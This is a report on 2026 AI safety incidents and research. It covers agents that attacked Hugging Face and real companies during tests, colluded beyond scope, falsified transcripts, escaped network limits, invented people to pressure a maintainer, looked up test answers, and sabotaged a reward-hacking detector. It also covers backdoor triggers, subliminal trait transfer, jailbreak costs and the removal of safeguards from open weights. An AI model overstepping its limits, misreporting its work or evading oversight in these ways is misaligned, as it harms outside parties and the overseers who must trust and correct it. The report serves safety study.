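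The evidence for a fault in the models is strong. The instructions allowed each agent to use only the specified flaw, and many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. Over 90% of the agents active on the shared message board at the time joined the attack. One agent stopped because of the harm it might do, then continued when another agent told it to go ahead. A few refused to take part. OpenAI believes the unauthorised cooperation came from training that taught agents to work together on shared tasks.

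OpenAI also made serious mistakes in setting up and supervising the test. It included tasks that may have had no solution and left out protections that its customers' systems have. It had programs that monitor agents' reasoning but did not run them during the test. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. Staff had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access as early as late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company did not act on several such signs. Better isolation would have protected Hugging Face but would not have changed the models' tendencies.

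The investigation had important limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, could not run the internal model and did not study how its behaviour had arisen in training. The measurement problem also affected their work, because they needed GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to help analyse about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes that they took some time to catch, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. Agents had falsified parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts, although the cases the investigators found were small and obvious.

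### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) identifies six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which provided the test environment.

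| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and carried on |
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it | Considered the possibility early on, then decided it was in a simulation |
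| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That reasonably explains how they began, because the models had instructions to break into a system and false information about which systems they could reach. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which reasoned in two of its four runs that the real company must be part of the exercise, and never stopped after recognising that the company was real.

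Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the software would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then mistook the real internet for a test, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. The usual worry is the reverse, that a model will recognise a test and behave better. If a model treats simulated harm as harmless, it can do real damage whenever it mistakes a real situation for a test.

Anthropic notes that only its newest model stopped, which might mean that newer models behave better. It also cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. The models faced different tasks, and the newest one had already broken into a company before it stopped.

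AISI had its own incident in the same month, described in its *Incident Report*. AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. This happened in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (about 21%) and 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into approving it. A human reviewer refused to approve it. AISI found no resulting harm.

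AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a badly written task implied that there was no legitimate solution. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed, which is evidence of a fault in the model, not only in the set-up. The 21% is a poor estimate of how common the fault is, though, because the runs were not independent. Later agents found and reused accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left online.

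### Kimi K3 and the open connection

In August, news reports said Kimi K3 had broken out of the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) sandbox. AISI was not involved in the test, its spokesperson told Insurance Journal (2026). Frontier Security, an American startup, ran the test using AISI's free software.

Ticong (2026) reports in *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* that Frontier had expected the sandbox to block outside access, but its settings allowed connections to GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Kimi K3 found the connection, downloaded the test's public files and searched them for solutions. Frontier saw this as a sign that the model lacked internal restraint. AISI called the company's claims inaccurate and said that users are responsible for configuring the software.

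Both the model and the test were at fault, but the model's fault was minor compared with those in the American incidents. Kimi K3 looked up the answers, which is reward hacking, but it attacked nobody. Frontier's comparison with American models is also shaky, since those models broke into real companies despite their safety training. The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) gives a better reason for concern, which is that anyone can already download Kimi K3. OpenAI, by contrast, could withdraw its internal research model after the break-in.

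### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra that it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, and that it sometimes went beyond its authorized tasks or misreported its actions. Reports of the decision mention no error in the tests, so this is the clearest 2026 case of a fault in the model itself.

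Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off behind the decision. The new model was less "lazy", as Mint puts it, or less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Persistence makes an agent more useful but also more likely to continue when it should stop and ask. A month earlier, OpenAI had named persistence on seemingly impossible tasks as one cause of the Hugging Face attack. It had begun to train against the problem, but its next planned release still fell short.

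The decision not to release the model also shows that tests can catch some alignment faults before a model reaches users. Jain told CNBC that OpenAI sets an extremely high bar for models it ships to users, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. But withholding a model from release does not prevent its use inside the company, where the July attack began. On 20 September, an agent in training, a different model from GPT-6.1 Astra, got around its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours.

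### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

These faults can reach other developers through shared training methods, copied weights or the text a model produces. Shared methods are the simplest route, because any developer that rewards agents for completing difficult tasks gives them the same opportunities to cheat, even if it never uses another company's model. Copied weights may not keep the same faults, because most people who download a model then change it.

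Betley and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behavior on unrelated ones. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw and doesn't mention it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including proposals that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

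The researchers also trained models on secure code, and on the same insecure code with the user asking for it for a computer security class. Neither dataset produced the effect, so the apparent intention behind the flawed code seems to matter, not just the code itself. One explanation is that the model learned from its original training data to imitate many kinds of character. Adopting a malicious character may be the easiest way to fit the new examples, and this then affects the model's answers on other subjects.

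In a further experiment, the training examples contained insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. The resulting model gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and almost never otherwise. Someone who did not know the phrase could test the model thoroughly and find nothing wrong.

The numbers warrant caution because Betley and colleagues chose questions that brought out the effect and used another AI model to grade the answers. On a broader set of questions, the rate was about 6%. The effect was also weaker in most of the open-weight models they tried, and saying something hostile in reply to a hypothetical question is very different from carrying out an attack.

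*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to real conditions. Anthropic's researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks they knew were vulnerable. After the model learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in other ways, and when asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversations, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent. Because the researchers supplied the cheats, the experiment cannot show how often this would happen by accident, but it does show that reward hacking, the first of the open problems, can produce the second, which is behaviour that looks good in one kind of test and bad elsewhere.

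### Traits that pass through data

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can pick up traits from training on another model's text, even when nothing in the text shows those traits. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After removing anything that didn't fit the required format, they fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same original model, on 10,000 sequences. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

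The same thing happened with a harmful trait. The researchers used a teacher that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, and they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers close to 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers. Filtering didn't help, apparently because the trait was in subtle statistical patterns and not in numbers that a person would recognise as suspicious.

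A simplified version of the paper's mathematics explains why. Let the teacher's weights differ from the original model's by a small change *d*. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original's by about *Jd*, where the matrix *J* describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. The student starts from the original weights, and training reduces the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. With a small step size *α*, one step changes the student's weights by *αJ*ᵀ*Jd*. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

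*d*ᵀ(*αJ*ᵀ*Jd*) = *α*‖*Jd*‖²,

which can never be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at worst sideways, whatever the subject of the data.

The proof assumes a shared starting point and small changes. In the experiments, traits passed between copies of the same model but usually not between unrelated ones. Subliminal learning is therefore unlikely when a company distils a rival's model into one it built from scratch, though the student could still copy bad behaviour that is visible in the answers. Hidden transfer is a greater concern among the many developers who start from the same open-weight model and share training data.

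### When thousands of developers adapt one model

Suppose 5,000 developers fine-tune the same open-weight model, and one in 1,000 happens to use data that causes misalignment, as the insecure code did. Five misaligned versions would then be in use. If one of them gives harmful answers 0.5% of the time, a 100-question test has a 61% chance of missing the problem. Its developer might then use it to generate training data for others who started from the same model. The one-in-1,000 rate is hypothetical, since nobody has measured the real one. Most such faults would do little damage because most adapted models have few users and modest abilities, but the danger grows if developers give these models more independence or start from more capable ones.

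Fixes can spread too, and some are easy to apply. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that a few hundred harmless examples could undo the effect of the bad fine-tuning. MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated, but this prevented most of the wider misbehaviour, such as sabotage, that had developed from cheating. Any developer can read these papers and apply the methods. A well-aligned open-weight model also gives everyone who adapts it a better starting point, and the mathematics of subliminal learning applies equally to good traits.

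But followers get the faults automatically, whereas they have to notice that they need the fixes, look for them and pay for them. The weights also lack some of what keeps the leading companies' products safe. The hundredfold reduction that OpenAI measured came from ChatGPT's instructions and control software. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has to build the equivalent, along with any monitoring of the model's reasoning. OpenAI had both but did not use them on the tests that led to the July attack.

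Whether alignment keeps up therefore depends on how long alignment methods take to spread. If alignment methods and capabilities both take six months, a follower that matches the ability of OpenAI's internal research model will have about the same alignment methods that OpenAI had when its agents attacked Hugging Face. If the methods spread faster than capabilities, the follower can apply newer methods to a model that is no more dangerous than OpenAI's was. It would then be safer than OpenAI was at the same stage, provided it also had the monitoring and isolation that OpenAI added after the attack.

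## Which safeguards against misuse hold once a model is public?

Most of the safeguards on a leading AI product run on the developer's servers, so the developer gives them up when it publishes the model's weights. Whatever training put into the weights, or kept out of them, carries over to every copy. But users can change the weights, so the protection this provides depends on how much work that takes.

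### What each safeguard depends on

| Safeguard | What it depends on | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks, monitoring and account bans | Every user going through the developer | No effect on private copies |
| Filters on requests and answers | Software running alongside the model | Developers can supply them, but users can leave them off |
| Updates and withdrawal | Control over every copy | The developer can stop offering the file, but existing copies stay as they are |
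| Trained refusals | The weights | Travel with the model, but a little further training removes them |
| Unlearning (suppressing knowledge after the main training) | The weights | Travels with the model, but rarely survives a few hundred steps of further training |
| Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | What the model never learned | Travels with the model and takes more training to undo |
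| Suppressing knowledge during the main training | The weights | Harder still to undo, in small experiments |

Filters still have some use after a model is released. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that users can trivially disable them, but that they help against accidental harm and unsophisticated misuse, and that other companies can build them into their products. One example is Shieldstral, a small open-weight model from the French company Mistral that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. A company that builds a homework app on an open-weight model has good reason to keep such a filter running, but someone planning an attack can disable it.

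### Refusals and the gpt-oss study

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the model for harm to find out what an attacker could do with it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not train a comparable model from scratch.

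Extra training cut the released model's refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. Before this training, it scored zero on a set of questions about creating biological threats because it declined to answer. Afterward, it scored higher than the researchers' estimate for human experts.

The team also trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They compared these with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" level of danger. The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others, while the two scored about the same on tests by the non-profit SecureBio. The biology version was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The hacking version scored below o3, and neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without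 hints.

OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss therefore depended on the model's limited capabilities, since its refusals had failed completely. The same test might give a very different result on a stronger model. Wallace and colleagues think that even small open-weight models may reach the High level if progress continues. They also warn against judging each release only by how much it adds to existing open-weight models, because a series of small steps can reach a dangerous level even if no single release looks like a big change.

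The study probably understates what a determined attacker could do, because the researchers had little training data in some areas and gave the model only basic tools. They were also assessing their own employer's product. But few developers have published anything similar. As of March 2026, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release (*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026).

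Some open-weight models rarely refuse dangerous requests, even before anyone tries to remove their safeguards. The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its hacking test.

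Making a safeguard difficult and expensive to remove protects less than it seems to, because once one person removes it and shares the modified model, others can use that copy without the skill or money the removal took. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

### Weights that resist tampering

Researchers have tried to train models so that their safeguards survive later fine-tuning. Developers of these methods often report that the safeguards withstand thousands of harmful training examples. But when other teams attack them, the most durable safeguards Casper and colleagues know of last only several hundred training steps. The more resistant methods also tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

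One explanation is that fine-tuning mostly changes how a model uses its knowledge and leaves the knowledge in place. Further training on a few examples can then make that knowledge accessible again. Some of these safeguards also disappear when a user trains the model on harmless text, so a company could remove one by accident when it adapts a model to its own documents.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

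A model can't recover knowledge it never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea using fairly harmless biology questions as a stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. The researchers filtered the training documents in two stages. First, a program approved every document that contained fewer than two terms from a list, such as "pathogen". About 92% of the documents passed. A small language model then read the rest and decided which were really about the unwanted subject. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power used for training. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document that contained two or more of the listed terms.

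The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models did no better than chance on one form of the biology test, and about as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The researchers tried to teach them the missing subject with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier defences, and training on unrelated text did not weaken their protection.

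This is a large improvement on a very low starting point. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that someone with suitable data could undo the *Deep Ignorance* filtering for less than $100 of computing time. AISI researchers worked on both this paper and *Deep Ignorance*, which makes the strongest case for filtering.

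Suitable data can be expensive to create. An earlier team spent over $200,000 on the collection of documents and questions used in *Deep Ignorance*. The *Deep Ignorance* researchers suspect that good training material, which could take tens of thousands of dollars and expert help to assemble, is a bigger obstacle than computing power. If so, filtering would stop a lone novice much more reliably than a state laboratory. But nobody knows how good the material has to be, and a competent group could again share its finished model with everyone else.

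Maiwald and colleagues also studied specialised biological models of the kind a modest laboratory could train. They trained protein models of five sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. Filtering made the models worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, especially at the largest size, and left their results on other proteins almost unchanged. Restoring the lost performance cost at most about $80 in computing time, but the researchers already had the proteins they had removed, so this figure excludes the cost of finding data.

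Undoing the filter took more resources in larger models, which is encouraging. But this trend among small models may not continue up to the size of Kimi K3, which has more than 900 times as many parameters as the largest of these protein models.

### Suppressing knowledge during training

Filters miss things, and a model can pick up part of a subject from neighbouring ones. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, therefore used some of the removed documents to push the model away from the subject. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in. Leaving out some details of the algorithm, an ordinary training step changes the weights *θ* to

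*θ* − *η*∇*L*(*θ*),

where *L* is the model's error in predicting the text it is reading, ∇*L* is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and *η* sets the size of the step. After every 50 of these steps, the researchers took one step on medical text with the sign reversed,

*θ* + *cη*∇*L*(*θ*),

with *c* usually equal to 5. This makes the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much fine-tuning each model needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives the results as multiples of the amount needed after filtering alone.

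| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering, with suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| 224 million | 1 | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| 521 million | 1 | 1.4 | 13.5 |
| 1,030 million | 1 | 1.5 | 20.4 |

The advantage grew with model size, although the largest model had a gentler setting (*c* = 3), so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others. The damage was fairly selective. The largest model's error was higher than an unfiltered model's by 4.09 on medical questions, 0.59 on biology questions and 0.16 on general ones.

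The barrier is still low in absolute terms. The largest model needed about 2.1 million tokens of fine-tuning to catch up in predicting medical papers, roughly 0.01% of the 20 billion or so tokens it was trained on. It remained worse than the filtered model at answering medical questions for longer.

Another technique confines dangerous knowledge to a small set of parameters during training, so that the developer can delete those parameters before release. Maiwald and colleagues point out that this produces two models, a complete one for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. A developer that only filters its training data would have to train twice to get both models.

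### What filtering does not cover

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. *Deep Ignorance* found that its filtered models did well on the biology questions when given a passage containing the answer. An added defence, which scrambles the model's processing of harmful text, prevented this, but no defence in the study held against every attack. The paper adds that a person who can find the right passage may not need much help from the model.

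Filtering training data also works better for removing facts than for preventing harmful behaviour. Removing toxic or hateful text does not reliably make a model harder to turn to harmful uses, and sometimes makes it easier. The researchers suggest this is because scientific facts are precise and come from few documents, whereas a model can learn to be rude or compliant from almost any text.

OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data used to train gpt-oss, but the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had not had the same reduction. Wallace and colleagues conclude that filtering "did not lead to easy wins". But halving the data is much milder than removing a subject, since a fact that appears in 100 documents would still appear in about 50. The result is therefore better evidence about weak filtering than about strict filtering.

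*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) adds the political objection that the same methods allow a government or company to suppress any information it dislikes. Someone who manipulates public data could even affect other developers' models without those developers knowing. Filtering is attractive for weapons knowledge because it is hard to undo later, but this would also make censorship harder to reverse.

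### Why hacking is harder to leave out

According to The Indian Express, Moonshot AI removed cyber-related material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data and reinforcement learning tasks, but kept general programming. The filtered model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5% for a similar unfiltered version. Independent testers had not verified these figures. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November 2026, and said it aimed not to release weights that would extend the frontier of hacking ability.

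Filtering doubled the model's failure rate on this test, from 9.5% to 19%. But the filtered model still beat its predecessor, so on these figures filtering would delay the spread of hacking ability by less than one generation of models. The figures also describe the model as Moonshot trained it, before anyone tries to restore what filtering removed.

Filtering training data works better for biology than for hacking, because much of the dangerous knowledge in biology consists of facts about particular organisms and procedures. Hacking relies more on the general skill of working out how a program can get into a state its author never intended, which programmers also use to fix bugs. A developer could remove every text about cyberattacks and still train a model that reads code closely, tests its guesses and keeps trying when they fail, which is most of what an attacker needs.

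The gpt-oss study supports this explanation. Special training in hacking barely improved the model, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, struggling with tools and dropping promising approaches too soon. If limited general ability held the model back, improving that ability for ordinary programming would also improve its hacking. Moonshot had a related difficulty. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that cyber-related content and tasks had unintentionally ended up in the company's training material.

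Filtering out hacking knowledge also hinders defenders, who look for the same vulnerabilities to repair them. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organisations inspect old software that gets little attention. A filter strict enough to stop attackers would probably remove much of this benefit.

The difference from biology is one of degree. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) notes that hazardous and harmless science share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure, so neither keywords nor cruder filters separate them cleanly. It proposes keeping hazardous sentences in the training text and putting a marker before each one, so that the model retains the knowledge but learns when to refuse. This might make a closed model more useful to scientists, but someone could still recover the knowledge from an open-weight model.

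### Closed models have holes too

A closed model can have every safeguard in the first table, but some developers use them far better than others. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, describes a test of four closed models in July with several hundred thousand automatically generated prompts. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, and FAR.AI calls one "universal" if it works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking. FAR.AI then calculated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak.

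| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | $58 for one that worked in every field; $24 for hacking alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | None found; probably over $14,000 |

The results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are among the best so far for layered defences, which combine refusals with filters and monitoring. The test measured all the layers together, so it can't show how much the filters contributed. FAR.AI warns that it did not try every known attack, and that its prices assume an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, expert attention increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. A price of $14,000 would deter a casual attacker but not a well-funded criminal group.

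Every leading model that Davies, an AISI researcher, discusses in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* was vulnerable. But the time needed to break some of them had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, which Davies credits to developers' investment in defences. A model's general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in its resistance, so stronger models don't automatically become safer. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

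Developers of closed models also have a chance to notice an attack in progress. Someone searching for a jailbreak may have to send thousands of suspicious requests through an account that the company can shut down. The same person can practise on a downloaded model in private for as long as they like.

When the developer of a closed model finds a flaw, it can fix the model for everyone at once, because every request goes through its servers. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users and encourage self-harm, and restored the previous version. It could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month by early 2026. A developer can take down an open-weight model or offer a safer replacement, which may slow its spread, but people who already have a copy can keep using and sharing it.

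Being able to fix a vulnerability helps little if a company doesn't look for vulnerabilities or is slow to fix them. FAR.AI says developers already use defences against every type of attack that broke the two weaker models. An attacker needs only one capable model whose safeguards fail, so each additional developer gives attackers another chance to find one, even if every developer keeps its weights private.

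### The open problems AISI names

AISI's safeguards team considers two techniques especially important for open-weight models: choosing training data carefully, and giving auditors full access to a model so that they can test how it behaves after harmful modification. It calls these ratings best guesses. On training data, the team wants to know how harmful abilities arise from the data, how a lack of knowledge shows up inside a network, and whether a developer could teach a model false information about dangerous subjects. *Deep Ignorance* tried the last idea with disappointing results, as the false documents often raised its filtered models' scores on the biology test.

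The longer list by Casper and colleagues, four of whom work at AISI, contains 16 open problems in five areas:

- **Training data:** which kinds of harm filtering can prevent; how to filter in many languages, in images and for very large models; and whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless text.
- **Training methods:** unlearning that survives tampering; changing a model's beliefs without side effects; and stopping a model from using harmful information that it looks up.
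- **Testing:** common standards for tests that include tampering; which modifications these tests should cover; how to find the most informative ones; and how to check thousands of models.
- **Gradual release:** whether a developer can keep part of a model on its own servers without users reconstructing it; how to make that arrangement fast enough; and whether secure hardware or encryption could restrict a model's use in practice.
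- **Tracing:** three problems in following models after release, with methods such as watermarks in the weights, tests of which model another one came from, and proof of how a developer trained it.

Solving the problems in testing and tracing would help developers and governments learn how dangerous a released model could become and where models derived from it went, but it would not stop anyone from misusing them. Solving the problems in training could create barriers to misuse, but Casper and colleagues are unsure whether models can be made resistant enough to matter, since even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. For models too dangerous for any of these methods, AISI also lists the option of not publishing the weights.

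## Are later developers less careful than the first?

Safeguards cost money and can drive away users, so a developer has to want them. The argument about diffusion assumes that some later developers won't. Ratings from 2026 mostly support this, since the three companies with the best safety grades also build some of the most capable models. But a well-funded American company got one of the worst grades, and several Chinese developers became more cautious towards the end of the year.

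### How nine companies compare

The widest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June, and seven outside experts used it to grade the companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. A safety framework is a company's published account of which dangerous abilities it will look for and what it will do if it finds them. Existential safety covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

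The overall score is the average across the six areas, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The winter scores in the table come from the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | Country | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Grade | Answered the institute's 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | US | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | Yes |
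| Google DeepMind | US-owned | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | US | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | 1.12 | 0.88 | D− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.98 | 0.87 | D− | No |
| xAI | US | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | China | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | France | – | 0.33 | F | No |

The gap between the leaders and the rest widened. On average, the top three lost 0.04 points and the next five lost 0.24, although Meta improved. Small changes in score mean little because the institute added a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. But xAI and DeepSeek each lost roughly half their score.

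The later developers did especially badly in risk assessment, which includes tests for dangerous abilities. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral all got an F in this category, and none has published a safety framework.

Some of this gap may reflect secrecy rather than carelessness. The five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey also had the five highest scores. Answering was one of the 37 indicators, and the answers supplied evidence for others. The institute admits that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to take companies' official reports as true. A company that tests its models thoroughly but doesn't disclose the tests would get a bad grade, though outsiders would also have no reason to trust it.

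Mistral instead argues, in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add whatever controls they need. This is partly true, because one indicator measures whether a model's safeguards survive fine-tuning, and an open-weight developer can hardly satisfy it. But Mistral also got an F for risk assessment and for governance, and publishing weights doesn't stop a company from testing a model first or protecting employees who report problems.

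The grades may also favour companies that see the danger as the institute does. Axios notes that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that its panel includes several prominent people who share that concern. Companies earn credit on one indicator for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

Even the leaders' grades are poor. None of the nine companies had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm. OpenAI told the institute that some outside testing happened only after broad use inside the company, which is where the July attack on Hugging Face began. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve developers and found that a company combining the best practices of all twelve would get 54%. The median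 score was about 18%, so a later developer could copy a typical early framework and still have a weak one.

### How GLM-5.2 behaved

Company grades depend heavily on policies and paperwork. Tests of the models give better evidence of what a user could do with them. They can also compare a later developer's model with a leading developer's at the same level of ability. This is fairer than comparing them on the same date, because a weaker model needs less protection. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) comes close to such a comparison. It rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability on par with that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier, and its findings on GLM-5.2's safeguards were mixed.

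| Test | GLM-5.2's result |
|---|---|
| 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose | Refused most, even when CAISI used a public jailbreak |
| 10 tasks that involved building a working attack on software | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | Answered more often than the US models, but less often than other Chinese models |
| Public attacks that try to hijack an AI agent | None succeeded |
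| Hijacking attacks that a program tailored to each model | Held out longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as closed US models |

An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads, such as an email, so that the agent works for the attacker instead of its user. Protection against hijacking matters to paying customers, so developers have a commercial reason to provide it, whereas refusing to help with biology mainly protects other people. GLM-5.2's pattern of strengths is roughly what we would expect from the externalities described in premise 3, though one model is weak evidence.

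SaferAI's evaluation found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks. The hacking result probably doesn't conflict with GLM-5.2's refusals of people who announce a criminal purpose, because it builds the same sort of attack for people who don't mention one. A real attacker would leave the purpose out. Public jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so someone could get more out of it by asking innocently than by using a jailbreak.

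The comparison with American models is an imperfect measure of how much care Z.ai took. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without extra filters, as a person who downloads it would, but tested the American models with the filters that the public gets. This fairly compares what an attacker can obtain, but it doesn't separate Z.ai's effort from the effect of releasing the weights. Z.ai may protect its own online service better than the downloaded model. CAISI also belongs to a government that sees Chinese AI as a rival, although CAISI credited GLM-5.2 with several strengths.

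UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a similar experience with other open-weight models. Safeguards barely interfered with AISI's tests, though DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused.

A company that started early, keeps its models closed and has a respectable safety framework can still release a model that is easy to misuse. Google DeepMind came third in the safety index, but its Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the two models that FAR.AI found cheap to jailbreak.

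### Chinese developers hold back

Z.ai looked more careful two months after GLM-5.2. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. Other companies had gone further by November, according to the journalists Ding and Anderson. Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot AI did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba launched its newest Qwen flagship without publishing the weights.

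Some of these steps are much stronger than others. A two-week delay gives defenders a little time. Reducing a model's ability makes misuse harder until someone restores that ability. Withholding the weights lets the developer keep control of every other safeguard.

Government pressure is an obvious explanation. In October, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, and the country's main economic planning agency then said it was speeding up new safety standards. The safety index's reviewers also attributed Z.ai's and Alibaba's grades largely to Chinese regulation, and one called deferring entirely to the government "complete passivity".

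But the timing doesn't fit perfectly. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the proposal. Moonshot filtered the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and it probably had to decide to do so before October too. Officials may have already told the companies privately what they wanted, or the companies may have expected the rules. The companies may also have acted for other reasons.

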